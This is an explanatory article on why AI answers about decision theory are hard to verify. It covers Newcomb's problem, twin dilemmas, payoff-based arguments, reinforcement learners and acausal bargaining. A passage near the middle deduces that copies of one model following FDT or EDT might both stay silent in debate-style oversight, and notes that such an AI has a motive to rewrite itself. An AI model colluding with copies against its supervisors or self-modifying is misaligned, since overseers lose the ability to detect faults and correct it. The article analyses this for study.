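# Verifying AI answers in decision theory without empirical ground truth

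## What is an AI asked when it is asked which decision theory is right?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. In most versions, the agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. People who accept this rule still disagree about which probabilities to use, because they disagree about whether an agent shouldَ count an act as evidence of things the act does not cause. For example, booking a doctor's appointment is some evidence that the person booking is already ill, but it does not make them ill.

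For most choices, it makes no difference which decision theory is right. It starts to matter when something in the agent's environment has predicted the agent, copied it, or reasons much as it does. Philosophers have argued over such cases for more than half a century without settling them, so someone who asks an AI system which theory is right has no accepted answer to check the reply against. How much of the reply they can check depends a good deal on exactly what they asked.

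### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the payoffs like this:

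| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. An EDT agent works out how likely the million is *given* each act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the agent goes. One-boxing brings the million whenever the predictor is right. Two-boxing always brings the visible thousand, and brings the million only when the predictor has made a mistake. So the expected values are:

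- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected payoffs for an EDT agent when the predictor's accuracy, p, is 0.5005. Above that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. David Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the general threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

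Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Nothing the agent does now can fill or empty the opaque box, so a CDT agent uses the same probability q that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, so CDT recommends it regardless of the predictor's accuracy, even if the predictor is infallible.

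*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) traces the whole disagreement between EDT and CDT to one term. If s is the hidden state of the world (here, whether the box is full) and a is the act, EDT weighs outcomes by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, while CDT weighs them by P(s).

Following CDT seems to lose money in Newcomb's problem, but there are other cases where EDT's advice looks superstitious. In one that Everitt and colleagues discuss, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them unwell. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause an infection, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so EDT recommends not petting it. CDT recommends petting it, which most people would call sensible.

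### Twins and transparent boxes

The other standard case replaces the predictor with a copy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these payoffs: if both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's and that defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. She defects, the twin reasons identically, and each leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too.

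Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. Whether each prisoner gets the million depends on whether the other, who serves as a replica, declines the thousand, and observing a replica is about the best way to predict what someone will do. Lewis allowed that a pattern of bits in a computer might also serve as the replica. He favored taking the thousand, however alike the two prisoners are.

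Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, takes a different view of what an agent controls. The agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and picks the output that would have the best results wherever that function is computed. Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display can infer the other. In the same way, the agent's twin and a predictor with an accurate model of her both compute her function, so an FDT agent cooperates with her twin and one-boxes. A parasite doesn't compute that function, so she has no reason to avoid the kitten.

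Wei Dai introduced a close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He framed it from the start as a question about what decision algorithm an AI with access to its own source code should have. A UDT agent evaluates a whole policy, a plan for what to do on each possible observation, across all the histories it cares about. It does not use its observations to rule out possibilities.

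In both cases so far, FDT and UDT recommend the same choice as EDT. They differ from EDT when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, as before. An EDT agent does too, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. FDT and UDT agents take only the second box.

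That looks perverse to many people. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate the expected payoffs when the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent disposed to take both boxes will nearly always find the second one empty, and can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent disposed to leave the thousand when the million is there, and to take it when it is not, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Before the prediction, CDT and EDT agents would both gladly sign a binding promise to one-box. Without such a promise, they take both boxes even when they can see the million. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that they are right to, even though people who choose irrationally end up richer. Whether the payoffs count against his view is part of the dispute.

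MacDermott and colleagues also put the theories in a common notation, which makes their differences easier to see. In the table, E(U) is expected utility. "Given act" means the agent reasons as if learning that she performs the act. "Given do(act)" means she imagines somebody setting the act from outside, which cuts its links to whatever would normally produce it.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
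|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | E(U) given do(act) and observations | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | E(U) given act and observations | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U) given do(policy), physical causes only | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | E(U) given do(policy), logical links included | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The third row shows that FDT combines two ideas that a person could accept separately. Choosing a policy without conditioning on what one has seen is enough to one-box in both Newcomb cases. Cooperating with a twin also requires the claim that one's own policy logically determines the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues count six combinations, so there are more candidate theories than the well-known ones. They also have a serious reservation about FDT, which is that nobody can yet describe, even in principle, how an agent would learn from observation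 what follows from a *logical* change to its own algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account of such reasoning, though they regard the gap as technical.

### Bargaining without contact

If an agent's reasoning is informative about a twin in the next room, distance should not matter much. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose other half contains his double, and argued that he could have a bird killed there just by throwing a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing". Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species on different sides of the universe that independently arrive at the same theory of rational choice. Acausal bargaining, which extends these ideas, means reaching mutually beneficial behaviour with agents one cannot contact by reasoning about how they reason. I do something you value because I expect agents who think as we do to each do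 their part. No message passes between us, so neither side ever learns whether the other kept the bargain.

### Questions with no answer key

When researchers test a judge, they use "ground truth" to mean an answer established independently of that judge, against which they can score the judge's verdict. Arithmetic problems have ground truth, and so do forecasts once the date has passed. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual" if, roughly, it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

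How hard a question is doesn't determine whether it is conceptual. Cooper and colleagues class the Riemann conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, as *not* conceptual, along with the question of whether a given compound can cause cancer. Mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof, and toxicologists broadly agree on what kind of study would answer the cancer question. There is no agreed method for settling the question of free will or the choice between CDT and EDT. Many topics contain both kinds of question. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is inconsistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

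Cooper and colleagues regard the missing ground truth as the main obstacle to making language models better at such questions. It is also an obstacle to supervision. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI. Researchers would ideally test such a method on questions whose right answers somebody already knows, but conceptual questions don't allow that test.

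### Three requests in one sentence

"Which decision theory is right?" can carry at least three requests, and they differ in how much a human can check.

A user may only want to know what a named theory recommends. This question usually has a ground truth, because the recommendation can be calculated from the theory's definition. For example, MacDermott and colleagues write at one point that CDT one-boxes when the boxes are transparent, but their table lists it as two-boxing. A reader can find the misprint by applying CDT's formula, without taking a view about rationality. The act has no effect on the contents of the boxes, and taking the second box adds $1,000, so CDT two-boxes.

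Even so, the calculation needs a definite theory and a definite problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refinements of EDT that two-box in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues found that when an agent acts repeatedly, EDT splits into two natural versions, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole future policy as evidence, while CDT has only one. The problem can also be badly defined. If the predictor forecasts only "one box or two", an agent who one-boxes exactly when it sees that the million is missing will falsify every forecast, and the problem contradicts itself. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. A good answer from an AI would state which versions of the theory and the problem it uses, so that a competent reader could follow the steps.

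A user may instead want to know which theory is *correct*. That is a conceptual question in Cooper and colleagues' sense. A defender of CDT and a defender of FDT can agree on every cell of both tables above and still disagree about which calculation a rational agent should perform. An AI that reproduces the tables perfectly has shown that it understands the dispute, but not that it has resolved it.

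Or the user may be asking which theory an AI system should be *built* to follow. People easily confuse this with the question of which theory is correct, but the two questions can have different answers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist can hold that two-boxing is the rational act and also that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand. On that view, a sensible engineer who expects a machine to face predictors would build it to one-box, even though one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises its own replacement is a poor candidate for the correct one, while some causal decision theorists accept that their theory can give this advice.

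The builder's own interests can also favor departing from an updateless algorithm. A comment under Dai's post describes two people who each program an AI. The AIs first face solo challenges such as Newcomb's problem, then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code, and each programmer receives his own AI's total score. The commenter reasons that if both programmers would defect when playing in person, they should program their AIs to defect too, even though this adds an ugly exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. Which AI to build therefore depends partly on whose payoff counts and on what the other designers are doing.

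An AI's design matters in practice because an AI is far more likely than a person to meet copies of itself and agents that can predict it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that other agents can duplicate or inspect its source code or model weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An AI that would pay to bind its later choices, as CDT and EDT agents would before the transparent-box problem, also has a motive to rewrite itself. The forum wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such self-modification as inherently risky, and extends the worry to successors that an AI may build.

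Cooperation between copies can also be unwelcome. Several proposals for keeping AI systems safe set them to police one another, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a weaker judge. MacDermott and colleagues describe the hope that each agent does best by exposing the other, which is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of one model might each be rewarded for reporting the other's faults, yet both be better off if neither reports. CDT agents would report, but EDT or FDT agents who recognise each other as twins might both keep quiet, and the overseer would learn nothing. This is a deduction from what the theories recommend; MacDermott and colleagues ran no experiment, and a trained model may not follow any one theory cleanly. Still, anyone who recommends building FDT agents, for example, is partly recommending when those agents will side with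 each other against the people supervising them, which nobody can assess from Newcomb's problem alone.

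## Why do payoffs not show which decision theory is right?

Payoffs from a simulation of Newcomb's problem don't show that an AI was right to recommend one-boxing, though they can look like convincing confirmation. A programmer could write one agent that takes one box and another that takes both, add a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and run the game a million times. The one-boxer would average about $990,000 a round and the two-boxer about $11,000.

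But the programmer doesn't need to run the simulation, which only repeats the arithmetic. As Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), anyone who accepts the description of the problem already has reason to accept the gap in winnings. Causal decision theorists have known about the gap since the 1970s, and they still take both boxes.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

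Lewis writes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers used to taunt two-boxers like him with the question in the title. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes his version of the argument behind the taunt from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. The argument is that everyone can see that one-boxing brings higher average returns in Newcomb problems, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that if everybody knows the supposedly irrational strategy will do better on average, then it is rational to play it.

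Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He follows Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Their wealth would result from the predictor's policy and would not show that they chose rationally.

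Wells makes the same reply with a variant he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player the day before and puts the million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players happen to take one box and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have some neural property that the predictor rewards. Wells acknowledges that an evidentialist can point to a difference. A player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, so EDT also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. A Newcomb player does learn something about the box from her choice, and the original dispute is over whether she should act on it.

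*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* gives another argument against the reply. In a Frankfurt case, an example from the literature on free will, a person does something of his own accord, but somebody else would have made him do it if he had been about to do anything else. Philosophers who use these cases typically claim that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who grants this can't also defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get rich.

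Lewis didn't expect his reply to win over one-boxers. He tried to construct a case that would embarrass them in the same way, in which a predictor announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice EDT condemns. The case is contradictory, because once the players believe the announcement, making the condemned choice is excellent news and EDT recommends it. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which one-boxers can still believe, and two-boxers can still deny, that rational people never knowingly pass up riches of this kind.

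### Two ways to count the same money

The disagreement persists because the two sides want different measurements. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one can apply EDT by observing similar agents face the problem and recording their choices and payoffs, but applying CDT requires a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns each agent an act that the predictor could not have foreseen. When agents are only observed, one-boxers finish far ahead. In the randomised trial, the opaque box is full equally often in both groups, so two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead on average. A simulation can produce either result, depending on how its programmer links the predictor to the agents.

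Two-boxers object that observing players compares people who had different amounts of money in front of them. One-boxers object that the randomised trial disables the predictor, and that an agent facing a reliable predictor has little use for advice about an unreliable one. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this exchange as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer tries several ways of giving both players the same opportunities, but finds that each requires someone to stop being predictable.

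She ends up leaving each player in her own series of games and counting something else: how much better a player did than she would have done by choosing differently in those same games. With a 99% predictor the figures are:

| Average per round | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Money on the table | $991,000 | $11,000 |
| Money taken home | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Gain over the other choice in the same rounds | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |

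On this view, one-boxers are like heirs who waste a little of their inheritance. Both players can agree on every figure in the table and disagree only about whether the second row or the third measures rationality.

The third row has awkward consequences in other cases, as Gallow acknowledges. Suppose envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 only if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y. People who take X average $10, while people who take Y get $20. But Y-takers squander $70 on average, because the X envelope they pass up is worth $90 on average, while X-takers squander only $10. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that X is the rational choice and accepts that she will end up poorer for it, which the one-boxer thinks is silly.

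In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues that the dispute is about when two people face the same choice. Ahmed counts choices as the same if the players have the same information. Schwarz, who is a two-boxer, counts them as the same only if everything outside the players' control is the same, including what is in the box. Supporters of FDT use a looser standard than either, on which someone who sees a full transparent box and someone who sees an empty one face the same problem. Each standard produces different payoff statistics and makes a different theory come out ahead. Schwarz admits that he has no argument for his standard that an opponent would have to accept, and says that the others have none either. He concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments "always beg the question".

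### Choosing the problems chooses the winner

A large tournament with many different problems would help get around this if one theory won nearly everywhere, but causal decision theorists have found problems in which following EDT loses money.

Arntzenius (2007) gives an example about baseball in *No Regrets*. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If an EDT agent hears that she will win, she prefers the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT agent reasons that her bet has no effect on who wins, so she bets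 on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts. The second objection is clearer if we divide the bettors by whether they hear that they will win or lose. In both groups, those who back the Red Sox do better. Red Sox backers do worse overall only because nine out of ten of them hear that they will lose. But an evidentialist who divides the bettors this way is reasoning much like the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who divides the players by what is in the box and finds that two-boxers do better. The evidentialist needs a reason to allow the first division but not the second.

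Wells built a case meant to avoid the objection that agents had unequal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gains her nothing. A predictor has forecast which she will do and set a light. The light is on if the box contains the check and he predicted she would take it for free, and off if it contains the invoice and he predicted she would pay. In the other two cases, he tossed a coin to set the light. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

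Suppose the predictor is perfect, and an EDT agent looks and sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would then prove that it contains the check, because the light would be off if she were going to pay and the box contained the invoice. EDT therefore values paying at $3,000. It values taking the box for free at about $2,667, because there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free would prove that it contains the invoice, a loss of $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,667. Either way, an EDT agent who looks will pay $3,000 for a box she could have taken for free. She can foresee this, so she spends the $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains an average of $1,000.

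An evidentialist might answer that the EDT agent does worse only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, and does fine. Ahmed, as Weatherson summarises him, answers instead that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations at the start, because each has different evidence about what she will do later. Weatherson responds that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence about their situations. If that makes a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing fails too.

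Weatherson adds a case of his own, in which changing one payoff changes which theory does better on average. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the agent sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. On heads, she announces "Up" whichever theory she follows. If she follows EDT, she announces "Down" on tails, so the demon can always work out how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. If she follows a causal theory that Gallow has defended, she announces "Up" on tails too, so the demon has to guess at random. She then gets 40, 400, 40 or 28 with equal probability, an average of 127. If the 400 is changed to 50, the causal agent's average drops to 39.5, below the EDT agent's 42. But that payoff is only possible on heads, where both agents announce "Up", so the change gives neither of them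 a reason to choose differently.

| Problem | EDT average | Causal average |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 99% predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Arntzenius's baseball bets | −$0.70 | +$0.70 |
| Wells's box and light | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Weatherson's coin, top payoff 400 | 42 | 127 |
| Weatherson's coin, top payoff 50 | 42 | 39.5 |

To combine rows like these into a tournament, the organiser would have to decide how often each problem comes up and for what stakes. With the stakes above, it takes about 490 rounds of Wells's game to cancel out one round of Newcomb's problem. The organiser would also have to choose the entrants. Weatherson counts at least four families of causal theory that disagree about cases like his coin, so "the CDT program" could mean several different programs. If the tournament includes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents who leave a visible $1,000 behind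 will beat both EDT and CDT. Supporters of FDT count that result in its favour, while Arntzenius calls such agents insane and uses their success to argue that getting rich doesn't prove an agent is rational.

### Which agent to build

The best defence of using payoffs is that an engineer only needs to know which agent to build. If the predictor will inspect the program after she writes it, her choice of program affects what goes into the box, so CDT and EDT both favour building the one-boxer. Schwarz says everyone agrees about this. A simulation also suits the engineer's question, because she can assign programs to machines at random and count the money each one earns after the predictor has read its code. This satisfies both theories' requirements for an experiment.

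An experimenter has to test the right thing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving will probably look better, since the benefit of fewer accidents outweighs the lost time. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that they are timid and start cutting them off, so trips take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment measures the effect of careful *acts*, but the manufacturer needs to know the effect of a careful *policy* that everyone knows about.

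Much of the practical disagreement, then, goes away for predictions made after the design is fixed, but not for predictions already made. If the predictor filled the box last week by forecasting what program the engineer would write, then writing the program is itself a Newcomb choice. Under CDT, she should build an agent that takes both boxes in that game, and under EDT, one that takes only one box, so the theories now disagree about designs as they did about acts. The same disagreement could arise when the car manufacturer updates its software, because the update can change what drivers come to expect but not what they have already concluded from older cars.

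The engineer also needs to know what her agent will encounter. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. In a world with many such demons, the best agent to build would be a stupid one, but nobody would conclude that stupidity is rational. Even in less extreme environments, she has to estimate how often her agent will meet Newcomb's predictor and how often it will meet Wells's light, and a table of payoffs doesn't contain those frequencies.

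An AI's user may also be asking for advice while already standing in front of the boxes, when it is too late to become a one-boxer before the prediction. Weatherson's deepest objection to payoff arguments is that they measure which theory a person would have been best off adopting originally. That is close to what an engineer building an agent wants to know, but it doesn't settle what the person at the boxes should do, unless one already thinks, as supporters of FDT do, that she should act on the policy she would have wanted.

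### Letting reward decide

An engineer might try to avoid choosing a decision theory by letting the agent learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Bell and colleagues proved that a common kind of reinforcement learner can fail to learn what works best.

Their results concern *value-based* learners, which keep a running estimate of each action's reward and come to choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing yields 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing yields 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. The predictor knows the agent's policy, which is its probability p of one-boxing, and fills the box with the same probability. The agent's average reward is then 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to one-box every time, which gives an average reward of 10.

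Suppose the learner one-boxes 80% of the time. The box is then full in 80% of rounds, so the average reward is 8 when it one-boxes and 13 when it two-boxes. Because two-boxing earns more, the learner does it more often. The box is now full less often, which lowers the average for both actions, but two-boxing still averages 5 more. If the learner keeps experimenting and its policy settles down, it can only settle on two-boxing every time, which earns 5 per round.

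Bell and colleagues prove this for a wide class of problems. If the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate, and it ends up choosing the actions it rates highest, then its final policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, although one-boxing earns twice as much. This doesn't show that causal decision theory is right, because philosophers also disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable.

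The result also depends on the set-up. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the particular act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task. In such tasks these learners find the best policy, which here is one-boxing. A learner that stops experimenting early may also stay with one-boxing, because it never gets accurate estimates for two-boxing. Earlier researchers studied learners that assign values to whole policies, and these end up with the policy that EDT rates highest among those they consider. So an engineer's choice between scoring acts and scoring policies strongly affects which theory the algorithm's behaviour will resemble.

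Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent must choose between two cities, and Death, who can predict its policy, goes where he expects to find it. The best policy is to pick a city at random with equal odds. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't do that, so its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues analysed only simple value-based algorithms and left other kinds, such as those that adjust a policy directly, for later work. Their theorem therefore does not cover language models trained on such dilemmas.

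Training on reward and running tournaments both require somebody to decide beforehand what counts as doing well. Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, has asked how anyone could verify that an AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws when nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw. Someone testing ordinary software can check it against its specification, but someone testing an AI's decision theory would first have to write down the right answer to Newcomb's problem, and Lewis would have marked as correct an answer that Yudkowsky and Soares mark as an error. Dai adds that even if researchers agreed on a definition, it might itself be flawed. He thinks they could only spend many hours searching the AI, or the definition, for anything that people would recognise as a flaw, and no amount of searching would show that they had found every flaw.

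## What else cannot be observed when the question is acausal bargaining?

In Newcomb's problem, the player's winnings don't show whether she chose rationally, but everyone can at least agree on what they are. Users who enter an acausal bargain on an AI's advice can't observe even the outcome, because they can't see whether the other agents exist, what those agents value, or whether they kept their side of the bargain.

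### From twenty letters to a multiverse

Oesterheld (2017) argued for acting on such advice in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can reply "C", which gives every other participant $2, or "D", which gives the sender $5. Each participant gets $38 if all twenty send C and $5 if all send D. Whatever the others do, a participant is $5 better off sending D, so standard game theory recommends it.

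But suppose the letter also says that Hofstadter chose the participants because they think alike about puzzles of this kind. A participant who sends C then has evidence that the others will send C too. If her choice raises the probability that each of the other nineteen cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points, C has the higher expected payoff under EDT. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality".

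Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many civilisations. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who care about things like art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a fascinating world full of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, each has a reason to help the other's cause. Oesterheld argues that we should help even agents who can do nothing for us, because our doing so is evidence that agents who can help us will do so.

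### A bargain with a million strangers

A toy case shows how much this reasoning depends on one number. Suppose cooperating costs us 1 unit of whatever we value. A million similar agents could each confer 0.001 units on us by cooperating, which makes 1,000 units if they all do. These benefits consist of things going better, by our values, in places we will never see. Let d be the amount by which our cooperating raises each agent's probability of cooperating:

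d = P(they cooperate | we cooperate) − P(they cooperate | we don't)

The expected benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × d, or 1,000d. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when 1,000d is greater than 1, that is, when d is above 0.001. The recommendation depends on how much our own choice changes the estimate, not on how cooperative the other agents are in general. A CDT agent gives the correlation no weight, so she counts only the 1 unit she would lose and refuses.

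Two advisers who both accept EDT could still give opposite advice. If one estimates d at 0.01, cooperating has an expected gain of 9 units. If the other estimates it at 0.0001, cooperating has an expected loss of 0.9 units. Most people would have no idea which estimate is closer to the truth. Even if a researcher could record both sides' choices in a laboratory, and about half the agents cooperated, the researcher would need around two million pairs of agents for each choice to distinguish a difference of 0.001 from zero with reasonable confidence.

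The toy case also leaves out the sacrifices of other agents who share our values. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) built a game-theoretic model of Oesterheld's idea, in which agents of different "types" have different values and circumstances. If we cooperate, other agents of our type probably will too, and they will also give up things we value. Treutlein shows that when there are very many agents, our own sacrifice hardly matters next to theirs. Suppose 99 other agents share our values and will certainly do whatever we do. Cooperating then means a loss of 100 units, and d has to exceed 0.1.

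| d | Expected benefit | Net gain if only we pay | Net gain if 99 like-minded agents also pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | +199 | +100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | +9 | −90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −99.9 |

Experience can't correct any of these estimates, because no reply arrives. People who cooperate see themselves lose 1 unit whether d is 0.2 or zero, and whether or not the other agents cooperated.

A reply would also undermine the bargain. Once an EDT agent knows what the others did, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, just as her choice in Newcomb's problem is no longer evidence about the million once she can see into the box. Oesterheld gives a similar reason for applying superrationality to distant agents and not to people on Earth. We usually have other evidence about how people near us behave, so our own choices matter less as evidence. The argument for cooperating therefore gets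 weaker as we learn more about how the other agents behave.

The problem remains even if a user is unsure about decision theory. Treutlein mentions an argument that any nonzero credence in EDT may be enough reason to take these bargains into account. Suppose a user gives EDT a probability of c, gives the rest to CDT, and weighs each theory's verdict by its probability. If only she pays, cooperating has an expected value of 1,000dc − 1. With d at 0.01, she should cooperate if c is above 10%. With a billion distant agents instead of a million, c only has to be above 0.01%, so a guess about the size of the universe could lead a user who is nearly certain that EDT is wrong to do what it recommends.

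### What physics and observation could inform

Some of the inputs are hard but ordinary questions about the world. Cosmologists could study whether the universe is large enough to contain many civilisations, and biologists could narrow down how often intelligent life evolves. But an AI that cited good physics would have supported only the first step of its argument.

An infinite universe would also make the arithmetic harder. The toy case's million would become an infinite number, and multiplying by it would no longer give a useful answer. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks a universe large enough for this kind of cooperation is most likely infinite. He thinks a solution to the general problem of comparing infinite amounts of value would probably leave his conclusions intact. He is more worried that there may be a continuum of agents and value systems, which could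 raise new problems that his model doesn't capture.

Evidence about what distant agents value is weaker. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values, but claims only that this gives some weak evidence. We also need to know how common different values are, because no trade is possible if everybody wants the same thing.

One of Treutlein's examples shows how sensitive the gains are to this. Agents of two types each divide their resources between two causes, and the value of spending on a cause grows with the square root of the amount. The best symmetric bargain leaves both types about 41% better off if each agent thinks half of the others have the opposite cause, but only about 5% better off if each thinks a quarter do. When the returns to spending are logarithmic, the gains fall more slowly. An AI could therefore get the physics right and still overestimate the benefits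 several times over because it misjudged how many agents have different values or how quickly the returns to spending diminish.

We could also learn something from observation about how similar agents are. Psychologists could measure how often people who understand these arguments reach the same conclusion. Programmers can compare two AI systems' code, and there are theorems about programs that read each other's code before choosing. For agents we can't inspect, Treutlein lists as an open question how to assess the dependence between their choices and ours. A survey of people would help only if we knew which distant agents resemble the people surveyed, and in what respects.

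### What the correlation means

Even with a complete description of every distant mind, we would not know what value to use for d, because decision theories differ on what d should measure. EDT uses the difference in conditional probability, and CDT in effect sets d to zero. FDT uses the logical link between our decision and those of the distant minds, which nobody yet knows how to calculate in general.

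For example, suppose evolution tends to produce cooperative temperaments in social species. Our cooperating would then be some evidence that we have such a temperament, and that agents who evolved in similar conditions have one too. An EDT agent who didn't already know her own temperament would include this evidence in d. An FDT agent would leave it out because a shared cause isn't a shared decision, which is also why she pets the kitten in the parasite example. Both agents could have the same data and calculate correctly, yet one might cooperate while the other refused.

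Treutlein concentrates on EDT and says he doesn't address what these dependencies are or how anyone could tell whether they exist. He also doubts that an agent can work out d before choosing. To predict a similar agent, we have to work out what a mind like ours would conclude in a slightly different situation, while that agent is trying to work out the same thing about us. Our prediction may depend on how we have committed ourselves to respond to the other agent. Max Daniel commented on a draft that this seemed closely connected to his own doubts about whether the idea has practical implications for humans.

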